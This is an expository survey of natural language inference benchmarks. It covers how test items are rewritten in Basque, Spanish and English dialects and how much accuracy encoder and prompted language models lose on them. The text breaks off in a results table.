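# Dialect, Non-Standard Spelling and Natural Language Inference: How Much Accuracy Language Models Lose and How to Measure It

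## What is natural language inference, and what makes a text non-standard?

Natural language inference (NLI) is a classification task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Taking the premise as true, the model gives the hypothesis one of three labels: entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. A pair of sentences with its correct label is called an item, and a model's accuracy is the share of items it labels correctly. Models that do well on standard text often do worse when people rewrite the same items in a dialect, in informal language or in unusual spelling.

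Bowman, Angeli and colleagues explained the task to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and a hypothesis for each label (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015).

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise mentions neither. |
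| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

The labels rest on common sense more than on strict logic. The couch sentence contradicts the premise only if both describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat and are neutral if they describe different boats. The researchers used photo captions as premises partly because a photo shows one specific scene. Even so, when four more annotators labelled a sample of the pairs, all five labels matched on only 58% of them, though at least three matched on 98%.

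Most NLI test sets contain the three labels in equal numbers, because annotators write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. Random guessing on such a set has an expected accuracy of 33.3%, and so does answering "neutral" every time. If a model ignores the text and answers entailment, neutral and contradiction with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, which add up to 1, its expected accuracy is *p*/3 + *q*/3 + *r*/3 = 1/3, because each label is correct for a third of the items.

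### The main test sets

Bowman and colleagues released their 570,152 pairs as the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premises are captions from the photo site Flickr, and about 2,500 online workers wrote the hypotheses. The sentences are short and literal, and Bowman and colleagues describe them as "largely fluent, correctly spelled English".

Captions cover a narrow range of English, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took the premises for *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and transcribed telephone calls. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and is meant to approximate the range of "modern standard American English". Standard here includes informal language. One telephone premise begins "someone else noticed it and i said well i guess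 that's true", with no capitals and no punctuation.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) extended the task to other languages in *XNLI*. They collected 7,500 new English items using the MultiNLI procedure and hired translators to put them into 14 more languages, including French, Swahili and Urdu. They copied the labels from the English items. About 5,000 items form the test set, and the rest are for development.

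Basque was not among those languages. Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *XNLIeu*, added it by machine-translating the English items and having professional translators correct the output. Because translated text has quirks of its own, they also built a smaller set from scratch, called the native part. Native speakers wrote three hypotheses for each of 207 sentences from recent Basque news, which gives 621 items. The instructions discouraged shortcuts such as adding "no" to make a contradiction. This shortcut is common in the older sets and lets a model predict the label from a single word. In XNLIeu, the Basque word for "no", *ez*, makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictions and 0.33% of those in neutral hypotheses, compared with 0.45% and 0.37% in the native part.

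Two dialect test sets are based on this work. In *Lost in Variation?*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025) had speakers rewrite the 621 native items in Basque dialects, and a Spanish translation of them in varieties of Spanish. In *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026), the same researchers had the larger translated test set of about 5,000 items rewritten in three Basque dialects.

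### How models take the test

There are two common ways to run a model on NLI. The older one uses an encoder model, which converts text into lists of numbers and cannot write text. Researchers give it the premise and hypothesis together and fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled pairs, usually from MultiNLI, to output one of the three labels. Encoders are small, typically under a billion parameters, and Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) note in *mmBERT* that they still predominate in classification where speed matters. The best-known multilingual encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, from 2019. In their tests, its base version scored 85.0% on English MultiNLI and averaged 74.6% across the languages of XNLI, while mmBERT scored 87.7% and 77.1%. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports XNLI results for each language, and the small version of mmBERT scores 85.7% in English and 62.7% in Swahili. Both are standard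 languages, so a model's score may be low even before dialect is involved.

Few languages have their own NLI training data, so researchers use three methods to work without it. In model transfer, they fine-tune a multilingual encoder on English and test it directly in the other language. In translate-train, they first machine-translate the English training pairs into that language. In translate-test, they keep the English training data and translate the test items into English. In tests by Heredia and colleagues, the large version of XLM-RoBERTa scored 83.8% on XNLIeu and 76.4% on the native part with translate-train. Both sets are in standard Basque, so comparing a dialect version of the native items with XNLIeu would wrongly count this gap of more than seven points as an effect of dialect.

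The newer way is to prompt a generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, without any NLI fine-tuning. *Lost in Variation?* uses prompts that limit the answer to one word: entailment, contradiction or neutral. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds solved examples, here one per label. A longer version, which the researchers call chain-of-thought, explains the task in more detail but still limits the answer to one word.

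Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers instead of having it write one. Heredia and colleagues put each pair into the template "[premise], right? Yes, [hypothesis]" for entailment, and replaced "Yes" with "No" for contradiction and "Also" for neutral. They took the label whose version had the highest probability under the model. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, presented the labels as a multiple-choice question and compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

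These details change the score a good deal. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024 before any training to follow instructions. Zero-shot accuracy was poor on nearly every benchmark. One example in the prompt raised it sharply, and the gains levelled off by about ten examples. A prompted model can even score far below chance. Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B, from 2024, got 9.16% on XNLIeu with one zero-shot wording and 38.50% once examples were added. A model that always picked the same label would have scored 33.3%, so the 9.16% probably comes more from answers outside the three permitted words than from misreading Basque.

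Encoders and prompted models both start with a subword tokenizer, which cuts the text into pieces called tokens. The most common method is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. That size is commonly 30,000 to 64,000 tokens for models of one language, and about 128,000 for Llama 3. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, give the example of "doing", which may be one token, and "doin", which may become "do" and "in". The model then has to combine two tokens to get a meaning it would otherwise get from one.

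### Kinds of non-standard text

A text is non-standard only by comparison with some norm. The norm for Basque is a common written form, based on the Central dialects, that linguists adopted at a congress in Arantzazu in 1968. In language technology, newspaper prose became the norm. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls this mostly a historical coincidence, since the field developed using a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles. She suggests that Wikipedia or social media might have become the norm if the field had started later. What counts as non-standard also depends on context. *We're Calling an Intervention* (2024) treats "I ain't" as non-standard by contrast with "I am not".

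The norm shapes language models through their training data. Developers train models mainly on standard varieties, and the automatic filters that clean the data disproportionately remove non-standard text, according to research reviewed in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026).

A rewritten sentence can differ from the standard in several ways at once. Its vocabulary may differ, as with "lift" and "elevator", and so may its grammar. Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024) note in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* that "I might could help you with that" occurs in the southern United States, Australia and elsewhere. Neither example has unusual spelling.

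Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, sort the sources of non-standard spelling by how they relate to speech. "Workin" reflects a pronunciation. "L8" for "late" does not, but it is probably deliberate, while "certianly" is probably a typo. They add that nobody can establish a writer's intention from the text alone, so telling the last two types apart requires guessing. Readers react to them differently. In their survey of 217 people, swapping two letters in "I'm available today" lowered its formality rating from 67 to 45 out of 100, and the writer's carefulness rating from 78 to 26.

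Typing errors and dialect are easy to confuse in a test set because both make a sentence look odd next to the original. Wegmann and colleagues used a program to alter the question "How do I hire an ethical hacker?" in two ways. The dialect version, "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?", adds one word and has no spelling errors. The typo version, "Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?", has standard grammar, but its misspellings are not part of any community's dialect.

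Register, or how formal a text is, varies separately from dialect. Speakers often use dialect in casual settings, but the Basque catalogue lists news sites that publish formal articles in the Western dialect, and the regional parliament of Biscay has minutes in that dialect. Western Basque also has its own written norm, with spelling and grammar rules that date from 2001. A dialect word can therefore appear in regular or irregular spelling. For example, the catalogue lists the Western word *oraindino* ("still, yet") beside *oraindiño*, whose added tilde is non-standard.

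Real rewrites vary in how many of these changes they combine. One Spanish sentence in *Lost in Variation?* reads "Me quedé completamente conmovido con esta despedida inesperada", roughly "I was deeply moved by this unexpected farewell". The rewritten version is "Me quedé completamente conmovío con ehta dehpedía inehperá". Four of the eight words are respelled to reflect pronunciation. An *s* before another consonant weakens to a breath, written *h*, which turns *esta* into *ehta*. A *d* between vowels disappears, as in *conmovío*. *Dehpedía* and *inehperá* show both changes. The vocabulary and grammar are still standard, so someone who reads the sentence aloud will recognise it at once.

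The instructions to the Spanish speakers contained a much more mixed example. A sentence about a friend who was left with no options when told that the bus would no longer come became "El socio se quedo botao cuando le dijeron que la guagua no pasaba ma".

| Standard | Rewritten | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| amigo | socio | Informal word for a friend |
| quedó | quedo | Missing accent, possibly a typing slip; as written, the form means "I remain" |
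| sin opciones | botao | Different expression ("stranded"), and a spelling that drops the *d* of *botado* |
| el autobús | la guagua | Regional word for a bus, used in Cuba and the Canary Islands |
| pasaría | pasaba | Different verb form |
| más | ma | Spelling that reflects a dropped final *s* |

If a model mislabels an item like this one, the error could come from the regional noun, the lost consonants, the missing accent or the slang. It could also come from a shift in meaning, because being stranded is not quite the same as having no options.

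### Why inference suits the question

Williams and colleagues argue that success at NLI requires little besides understanding sentences well. A translation system must also produce fluent text, so a poor translation may result from weak understanding or weak writing. An NLI system only has to choose one of three labels, and the correct label does not depend on the variety of English. "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence about dogs in the field whether the writer uses British spelling, American spelling or African American English. Researchers can therefore change the wording, keep the label and see whether the model's answer changes.

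The method works only if the meaning doesn't change, since even a small shift can change a label. Conneau and colleagues found an English item in which "standing" entailed "upright". The Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright", which turned the entailment into a contradiction. In the uncorrected machine translation of XNLIeu, "No, I live off campus" became "I don't live off campus". A model that gives the right answer for the altered sentence is marked wrong, because the answer key still has the old label.

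Such cases seem to be rare in careful translations. Two bilingual annotators who relabelled samples of XNLI recovered the original label for 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones. A dialect rewrite needs the same kind of check, especially when its author could change words, grammar, spelling and tone at once.

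## How is a test set rewritten in dialect while its correct answers stay the same?

There are three main ways to turn a standard test set into a dialect one. Researchers can pay native speakers to rewrite it, write a program that applies grammar rules, or prompt a language model. Whichever method they use, they want to put each item into another variety without changing its label. A test set is matched if every rewritten item has a standard counterpart, which lets researchers compare a model's answers to the two versions item by item.

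### Rewriting by native speakers

For the 2026 catalogue of Basque resources, Bengoetxea and colleagues had native speakers rewrite the roughly 5,000 test items of XNLIeu in the Western, Central and Navarrese-Lapurdian dialects. One person worked on each dialect, and all three had studied translation. Every version has the same items, so researchers can compare the dialects with each other as well as with the standard. Researchers could not compare dialects with each other in the earlier set of 621 items, because its dialects did not cover the same content.

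Having speakers rewrite every sentence is a lot of work. With three hypotheses per premise, 5,000 items contain roughly 1,700 premises and 5,000 hypotheses, so at one minute per sentence a single dialect would take more than 110 hours. Checking existing text is much faster. For *DialectGen* (2025), a dialect benchmark for systems that make images or video from text, 17 dialect speakers judged 6,552 short prompts in 21.84 hours, for a total of $327.60. That is 12 seconds and five cents per prompt, though an NLI pair would take longer to judge.

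The Basque set's main weakness is that it has only one writer per dialect. Bengoetxea and colleagues measured how far each version had moved from standard Basque using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The averages were 15.56 for Western, 24.73 for Central and 29.36 for Navarrese-Lapurdian. This order is surprising because standard Basque is based on the Central dialects, so the Central version should be the closest to it.

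The likely explanation is that the Central writer often changed the word order, while the Western writer mostly kept it. Basque word order is flexible, and reordering words adds a lot to the Levenshtein distance. Turning "doing" into "doin" takes one edit, but turning "he did" into "did he" takes six, even though the words are the same. If a model did worse on the Central items than on the Western ones, the cause could be the dialect or the writer's preferred word order.

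For *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), a benchmark for Indian dialects, two native speakers of each dialect independently worked on the same 5% of the data. Their agreement averaged 0.89 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers credit this to their guidelines, which covered matters such as spelling, local vocabulary and loanwords. Such guidelines make a data set more consistent, but they probably also remove some of the variation found in real writing.

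When speakers rewrite a text in dialect, they also carry over anything odd in it. The Basque items began as English sentences, and their dialect versions keep the same subject matter.

### Rewriting by grammar rules

Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, turned linguists' descriptions of African American English into a program. It has rules for 11 grammatical features, and they ran it on several existing English test sets, including MultiNLI. The program first uses a parser to mark each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. Each rule then looks for one kind of structure and changes it. Here are three of the rules applied to a constructed sentence:

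| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| (Original) | Rolanda's brother doesn't have a camera. |
| Drop the possessive *'s* | Rolanda brother doesn't have a camera. |
| Use one verb form for all persons | Rolanda brother don't have a camera. |
| Mark the negation on the object too | Rolanda brother don't have no camera. |

The rules apply only under certain conditions. The negation rule, for example, applies to an indefinite object such as "a camera" but not to "the camera" or a name.

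The program also replaces words and spellings, using a list that the researchers extracted automatically from tweets. They started with 2,460 word pairs and removed bad pairs by hand, such as "mom" paired with "gramps", which left 1,988. When a standard word has several counterparts, the program picks one at random. These replacements affected 69% of the MultiNLI items, far more than any grammar rule.

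African American English speakers in Atlanta then checked the grammar rules, with three people judging each of 2,556 sentence pairs. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, but all three accepted only 58% to 85%. Ziems and colleagues left out the rules that insert constructions with the word *ass*, because the speakers found them sensitive. These unchecked rules changed 30% of the items in the MultiNLI data, more than any other grammar rule.

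Most errors came from applying a rule where a speaker would not. The possessive rule should not change the brand name Reese's Pieces, for example, and the rule for *done* produced "a persistent problem which done not been solved". Even when each change is correct, the result can be unnatural, because the program uses these features wherever it can, while speakers use them more in some situations than in others.

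*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 features and 50 English dialects. The features come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which linguists record how common each of 235 features is in each variety. The program applies an obligatory feature every time it can, a moderately common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. If a sentence has room for one moderately common feature and one rare one, and the program decides on each independently, it adds both in 18% of cases (0.6 × 0.3) and neither in 28% (0.4 × 0.7). Researchers can change these probabilities or switch on one feature at a time.

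Some of the rules restructure the whole sentence. One turns "The boy was scolded by his teacher" into "The boy give his teacher scold", a passive found in Singapore English.

For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 sentence pairs. A rule was scored only if it had at least five different test sentences, and 92 of the 189 rules did. All 92 were correct more than 81% of the time, and 55 were always correct.

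Whole sentences were correct less often than single rules were. On questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, speakers judged 82.7% of the altered Chicano English questions fully correct, but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones. Indian English has more features that differ from the standard, so each question has more changes that could be wrong. If every change were correct 95% of the time and errors were independent, a sentence with eight changes would be fully correct only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

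The rules take almost no effort to run, but experts have to write them, and Multi-VALUE depends on an atlas that covers only English. It also leaves out vocabulary, because Ziems and colleagues found no general rules for it. They tested the program on question answering, translation and database queries. The rules work on any English text, so they would also run on NLI items.

### Rewriting by a language model

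A language model can change vocabulary, grammar and tone together without any rules, but it can also change the content. Ziems and colleagues compared VALUE with a rewriting system built on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that the GPT-2 system produced more varied sentences but also invented details and left others out, including a person's name.

In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, to rewrite text from 12 test sets in five dialects: African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singapore English. They gave it three example translations from eWAVE for each dialect. They also ran Multi-VALUE on the same material, but it often failed to finish. In Chicano English, for example, it completed only 35.5% of the items from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

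Gupta and colleagues then removed outputs that were too close to the original, using a measure of word overlap called BLEU. Its standard formula is

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the rewritten text that also occur in the original, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. *B* is a penalty that applies when the rewritten text is shorter than the original. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded rewrites that scored above 0.7.

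Whether the filter removes an item depends heavily on sentence length. African American English allows "Two dogs running through a field" for "Two dogs are running through a field". The four shares are 6/6, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and *B* is about 0.85, so BLEU is 0.51 and the filter keeps the item. If the same feature removes one word from the middle of a 20-word sentence, BLEU is about 0.86, which is high enough for the filter to remove the item. The filter also removes far more items from some dialects than from others. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, it removed 70% of the Indian English versions and 0.5% of the Jamaican ones. The remaining Indian English items are unusually far from standard English, so they are harder than a typical sample of that dialect.

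Native speakers of each dialect rated 120 of the outputs for faithfulness to the original, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were between 6.19 and 6.45, but an average of 6.4 is possible even if 10% of the outputs completely changed the original's meaning and scored 1, as long as the rest scored 7.

*EnDive* includes no standard NLI dataset. The closest is FOLIO, in which the model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from several statements, but FOLIO tests formal logic more than common sense.

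Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Trans-EnV*, divided the rewriting into small steps and gave them to three models:

1. GPT-4 writes a guideline for each feature. The guideline has yes-or-no questions about whether the feature fits a sentence, followed by instructions for applying it. For *myself* in place of *I*, it first asks whether "I" is part of a joint subject, so "My brother and I left" qualifies and becomes "My brother and myself left".
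2. Gemma 2 27B applies the guidelines to a sentence one after another, in random order.
3. Llama 3.3 70B compares the meaning before and after each change. If it finds that the meaning has changed, the program drops that change.

The researchers produced 38 varieties this way. Eighteen are dialects, and the other 20 imitate learners of English with ten first languages, each at two levels of ability. Rewriting a test set took about two to eleven hours on two graphics cards. The collection has about 952,000 items.

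The meaning check is the weak point. When people reviewed a sample of its decisions, its precision was 83.6%, so about one in six of the changes it accepted had altered the meaning. In one maths problem, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". The prompt for the check includes an instruction to ignore grammar and missing or incorrect prepositions. That is risky for NLI, where "she walked to the station" and "she walked from the station" can have different labels.

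Many items also stay unchanged because no guideline applies to them. On average, 63% to 92% of items in the dialect versions had at least one change, depending on the test set. The unchanged items make the average gap look smaller because they are identical to the standard ones. Graduate students chosen for their knowledge of English grammar reviewed the rewriting, so their approval does not show that dialect speakers would find the sentences natural.

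All six main test sets in *Trans-EnV* contain questions to answer or sentences to complete, and none is an NLI set. Both projects therefore offer methods that researchers could use on NLI, but no measurements of standard NLI.

In the Basque catalogue, Bengoetxea and colleagues tested the same idea in a language with far less text to train on. They used Latxa, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for Basque, to rewrite short stories from a commonsense test in the Western dialect. One prompt explicitly allowed non-standard spelling and another did not. Two speakers of the Western dialect then chose the more Western sentence in each of 540 pairs. They never chose a standard sentence over a rewritten one, and they found the rewrites from the prompt that allowed non-standard spelling slightly more Western than the others.

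The model still left some sentences unchanged, such as *Koldo esnatu da* ("Koldo has woken up"), and the speakers noticed several errors although nobody had asked them to look for any. Both prompts used the same solved example, which respells *joan* ("gone") as *jun*, so even the second prompt encouraged non-standard spelling. The example also translates one repeated sentence in two ways, once with the verb *dauz* and once with *ditu*, although the instructions require identical translations. This kind of inconsistency would be a problem in an NLI set, because each premise appears in three items.

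A larger problem for NLI is that the speakers judged only how Western a sentence sounded. The paired sentences often had unrelated content, so comparing them could not show whether a rewrite had kept the original meaning.

### Which sentence to rewrite

Researchers can rewrite the premise, the hypothesis or both. Take the premise "Rolanda's brother doesn't have a camera" and the hypothesis "Rolanda's brother doesn't have a digital camera". The label is entailment, because someone with no camera has no digital camera. The three rules from the earlier table give four versions of the item:

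| Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words also in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Rolanda's brother doesn't have a camera. | Rolanda's brother doesn't have a digital camera. | 6 of 7 |
| Rolanda's brother doesn't have a camera. | Rolanda brother don't have no digital camera. | 3 of 7 |
| Rolanda brother don't have no camera. | Rolanda's brother doesn't have a digital camera. | 3 of 7 |
| Rolanda brother don't have no camera. | Rolanda brother don't have no digital camera. | 6 of 7 |

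The label is the same in every row, but the two mixed pairs share only half as many words as the others. NLI models often predict entailment when two sentences share many words. Ziems and colleagues rewrote only the hypothesis, one dialect feature at a time, and for changes in vocabulary and verb endings the most common new error was to call an entailment neutral. They suggest that the loss of shared words may be the reason. A drop in accuracy on mixed pairs can therefore come from the dialect itself or from the mismatch between the two sentences.

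Pairs that mix dialect and standard English are realistic for some uses, such as a dialect speaker searching documents written in standard English. For CoQA, Ziems and colleagues rewrote only the questions and kept the passages in standard English. They also rewrote questions about database tables, which have no dialect, and the losses were about as large. They take this as evidence that the mismatch between question and passage does not fully explain the losses, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

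Rewriting both sentences in dialect removes the mismatch and suits cases such as two messages from the same community. The Basque pairs are of this kind, since the speakers produced fully dialectal versions. A researcher who can produce all four versions can measure the effect of the mismatch directly.

### Keeping the labels valid

A rewrite can change the correct label and still look perfectly normal. African American English allows "I seen him" for "I have seen him", so imagine a simple rule that drops *have*, *has* and *had* before another verb:

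| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The guests had left when Dana arrived. | The guests were gone before Dana arrived. | Entailment |
| Rewritten | The guests left when Dana arrived. | The guests were gone before Dana arrived. | Contradiction |

In the rewritten premise, the guests are still there when Dana arrives. The word "left" has the same form with or without "had", so the sentence looks fine, but the old label is no longer correct. If 2% of the items in a set had this problem, a reader who understood the dialect perfectly would still score two points lower on the rewritten set than on the original.

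Readers who don't know the dialect can make the opposite mistake and reject a correct label. They may think the two negatives in "don't have no camera" cancel out, or that the boy in the Singapore English example is scolding the teacher. Anyone who checks the labels therefore needs to know the dialect well.

The errors reviewers catch depend on the question they are asked. The speakers in Atlanta were asked, "Do the words and the order of the words make sense?" That question tests grammar well, but "The guests left when Dana arrived" would pass even if the rewrite had changed the meaning. It is better to ask whether the meaning has changed, and better still to ask for the label.

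In a fresh labelling, speakers choose a label for each rewritten pair without seeing the old one. They should also label some standard items, because the XNLI check showed that people disagree about those too. If the same speakers chose the original label for 85% of the standard items and 78% of the dialect items, the seven-point difference would suggest that some rewrites were damaged or unclear. All five projects in this section that rewrote existing labelled test sets kept the original labels.

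Relabelling a random sample is enough to detect whether many labels have changed. If a sample of *n* items contains no changed labels, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/*n* of the labels in the whole set have changed. That limit is 1% for 300 items and 2.5% for 120.

Researchers can then repair or remove the doubtful items. For Multi-VALUE, speakers rephrased or discarded faulty questions, which reduced the number of altered Indian English questions from 6,825 to 5,289. Researchers who remove an item from a matched test set must also remove its standard counterpart. Counting the labels again is also worthwhile, because if most of the removed items are contradictions, always answering "neutral" will score more than 33.3%.

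Removing sentences with errors also affects how hard the test set is. Sentences with many changes are more likely to contain an error, so those that remain tend to be closer to the standard language. The BLEU filter in *EnDive* has the opposite effect because it removes lightly changed sentences.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Authenticity | Control | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | Highest, but a single writer's habits can look like dialect | Low, since words, grammar and spelling change together | Low, with weeks of work per dialect |
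| Grammar rules | Moderate, since linguists have recorded the features but the program may use too many at once | High, since researchers can switch each feature on or off | High for English, low for languages without a similar atlas |
| Language model | Depends on the model and the dialect | Low with a general prompt, higher with a guideline for each feature | High, with hours of computing per test set |

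A program and human speakers can also share the rewriting. Ziems and colleagues made a second, more reliable version of their MultiNLI data by showing the program's output to African American English speakers, who could accept each rewrite or write their own. The speakers accepted 3,489 rewrites and replaced 930, about one in five. Writing their own also let the speakers add features that the program lacked, such as the *be* that marks a habitual action.

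## How much accuracy do models lose when native speakers rewrite the test?

Models lose the most accuracy on Basque. When native speakers rewrote standard Basque items in dialect, encoder models lost about three percentage points on average and prompted models lost about eight. The losses were around two points in Spanish and one and a half in Vietnamese. These figures come from small test sets, and the speakers often changed more than the dialect.

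### The Basque and Spanish rewrites

Bengoetxea and colleagues recruited twelve Basque speakers for their 2025 test set, XNLIvar. Seven were from Gipuzkoa, four from Biscay and one from Navarre, and each speaker rewrote about 20 short sentences. All twelve had a university degree and experience in language technology, so their writing may not be typical of other speakers.

The instructions asked for informal language as well as dialect. Speakers were to write each sentence as they would say it themselves, and any change of register or dialect was welcome. The Basque instructions gave this example:

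| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard | Bi dantzari horiek dantza hunkigarria eskaini zuten herriko frontoian. |
| Rewritten | Bi dantsari hoiek dantza emozionantia eskeiñi zuten herriko frontoien. |
| Meaning | Those two dancers performed a moving dance at the village pelota court. |

Four words change only in spelling or ending, to match a local pronunciation. The fifth change replaces *hunkigarria* ("moving") with a Spanish loanword, which is at least partly a matter of register. An accuracy gap on this set therefore measures the combined effect of dialect and informality.

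One speaker also supplied versions in a familiar form of address, in which the Basque verb marks whether the listener is a man or a woman. "Koldo has woken up" is *Koldo esnatu da* in neutral speech and *Koldo esnatu duk* when said to a male friend. Out of context, the second version can also mean "you have woken Koldo". Familiar forms account for 57 of the 298 rewritten Basque sentences. Bengoetxea and colleagues class another 223 as dialectal and 18 as general rewrites.

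The 621 original items became 894 because some sentences have several versions. The paper does not state whether the speakers rewrote premises, hypotheses or both, but they probably rewrote only premises. The original set has 207 premises with three hypotheses each, and 298 premises with three hypotheses each would make exactly 894 items. The workload also fits, since twelve people rewriting 20 sentences each produce about 240 sentences, while rewriting every premise and hypothesis would have required at least 828.

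If each item pairs a dialect premise with a standard hypothesis, part of the accuracy gap could come from the mismatch between them, although Bengoetxea and colleagues found no sign that word overlap mattered.

For Spanish, Bengoetxea and colleagues translated the Basque items with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reviewed the output by hand. Six speakers then rewrote the sentences: two from Cuba and one each from Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife. Some found it difficult to add any dialect features. The researchers class 27% of the Spanish rewrites as general rewrites, compared with 6% of the Basque ones. Other speakers gave more than one version, such as *digamo* and *digamoj* for *digamos* ("let's say"), bringing the total to 666 items. Because 666 is 222 × 3, the speakers probably rewrote only the premises here too.

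The paper does not describe any relabelling of the rewritten items. In one published Basque example, "with this unexpected farewell" in the standard sentence becomes "with that unexpected farewell" in the dialect version. Such a small change would rarely affect the label, but a larger one could.

### Encoder models

Bengoetxea and colleagues tested two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and the large version of XLM-RoBERTa. They used model transfer (training on English pairs), translate-train (training on translated pairs) and translate-test (translating the test items into English).

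| Model and method | Basque: standard → dialect | Gap | Spanish: standard → dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, model transfer | 72.09 → 68.24 | 3.85 | 74.02 → 73.07 | 0.95 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-train | 75.63 → 73.21 | 2.42 | 74.61 → 73.72 | 0.89 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-test | 75.85 → 71.63 | 4.22 | 73.86 → 71.77 | 2.09 |
| mDeBERTa, model transfer | 70.21 → 67.26 | 2.95 | 74.13 → 71.57 | 2.56 |
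| mDeBERTa, translate-train | 72.14 → 69.77 | 2.37 | 72.25 → 70.77 | 1.48 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-test | 72.68 → 70.28 | 2.40 | 72.30 → 69.89 | 2.41 |

Accuracy fell in every case, by an average of 3.0 points in Basque and 1.7 in Spanish. The Spanish drop was less than one point in only two of the six cases, although Bengoetxea and colleagues write that this was true of most. With mDeBERTa and translate-test, accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both languages.

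Both models lost the least accuracy with translate-train in both languages, and XLM-RoBERTa lost the most with translate-test. Machine translation may garble dialect before it reaches the encoder, but that cannot fully explain the larger loss. Both encoders received the same English translations, yet on those from Basque, XLM-RoBERTa lost 4.2 points and mDeBERTa only 2.4.

Gaps of a point or less are hard to interpret. On the same standard Basque items, Heredia and colleagues, who built the native set, reported 76.4% for XLM-RoBERTa with translate-train, while Bengoetxea and colleagues got 75.63%. Training the same kind of model again moved the score by almost as much as the Spanish rewrites did. Testing one trained model on both versions removes some of this noise, but another training run could still produce a different gap.

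The repeated sentences distort the results as well. In the 894 Basque items, some premises appear once and others several times, so an easy premise can count repeatedly. To correct for this, Bengoetxea and colleagues also made versions with just one rewrite per original item. They reported results on them for the best encoder and the best prompted model in each language:

| Language and model | Standard | All rewrites | One rewrite per item | Gap, all rewrites | Gap, one per item |
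|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, XLM-RoBERTa | 75.63 | 73.21 | 71.77 | 2.42 | 3.86 |
| Basque, Gemma 2 27B | 68.28 | 61.52 | 60.39 | 6.76 | 7.89 |
| Spanish, XLM-RoBERTa | 74.61 | 73.72 | 73.00 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 70B | 77.29 | 75.52 | 77.13 | 1.77 | 0.16 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because every rewritten item has exactly one standard counterpart. Both Basque gaps grow by more than a point. In Spanish, the encoder's gap nearly doubles and Llama's almost disappears. XLM-RoBERTa's Basque gap of 3.86 points means that, out of 621 items, it answered 24 more correctly in the standard version than in dialect. Bengoetxea and colleagues report that this gap is highly significant, which is surprising for a difference of that size.

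HiTZ, the Basque research centre where the three researchers work, has made the data public as *XNLIvar*. The release contains the full sets, the sets without repetitions and the English translations, so other researchers can compare a model's answers item by item.

Accuracy loss varies more among encoders trained only on Basque. In the same study, RoBERTa-EusCrawl fell from 73.43% to 72.24% and BERTeus from 68.81% to 63.67%, both with translate-train. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) trained nine more Basque encoders from scratch, one for each combination of three sizes and three kinds of training text. The standard text came mostly from news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, and the diverse text from social media and older books. They fine-tuned every model on the machine-translated Basque pairs and averaged the results of three runs.

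| Training text | 51 million parameters | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.31 → 65.21 | 71.28 → 68.05 | 74.93 → 74.05 |
| Diverse | 61.89 → 58.50 | 66.72 → 65.14 | 64.52 → 63.68 |
| Both | 66.51 → 62.30 | 67.95 → 64.91 | 72.79 → 72.82 |

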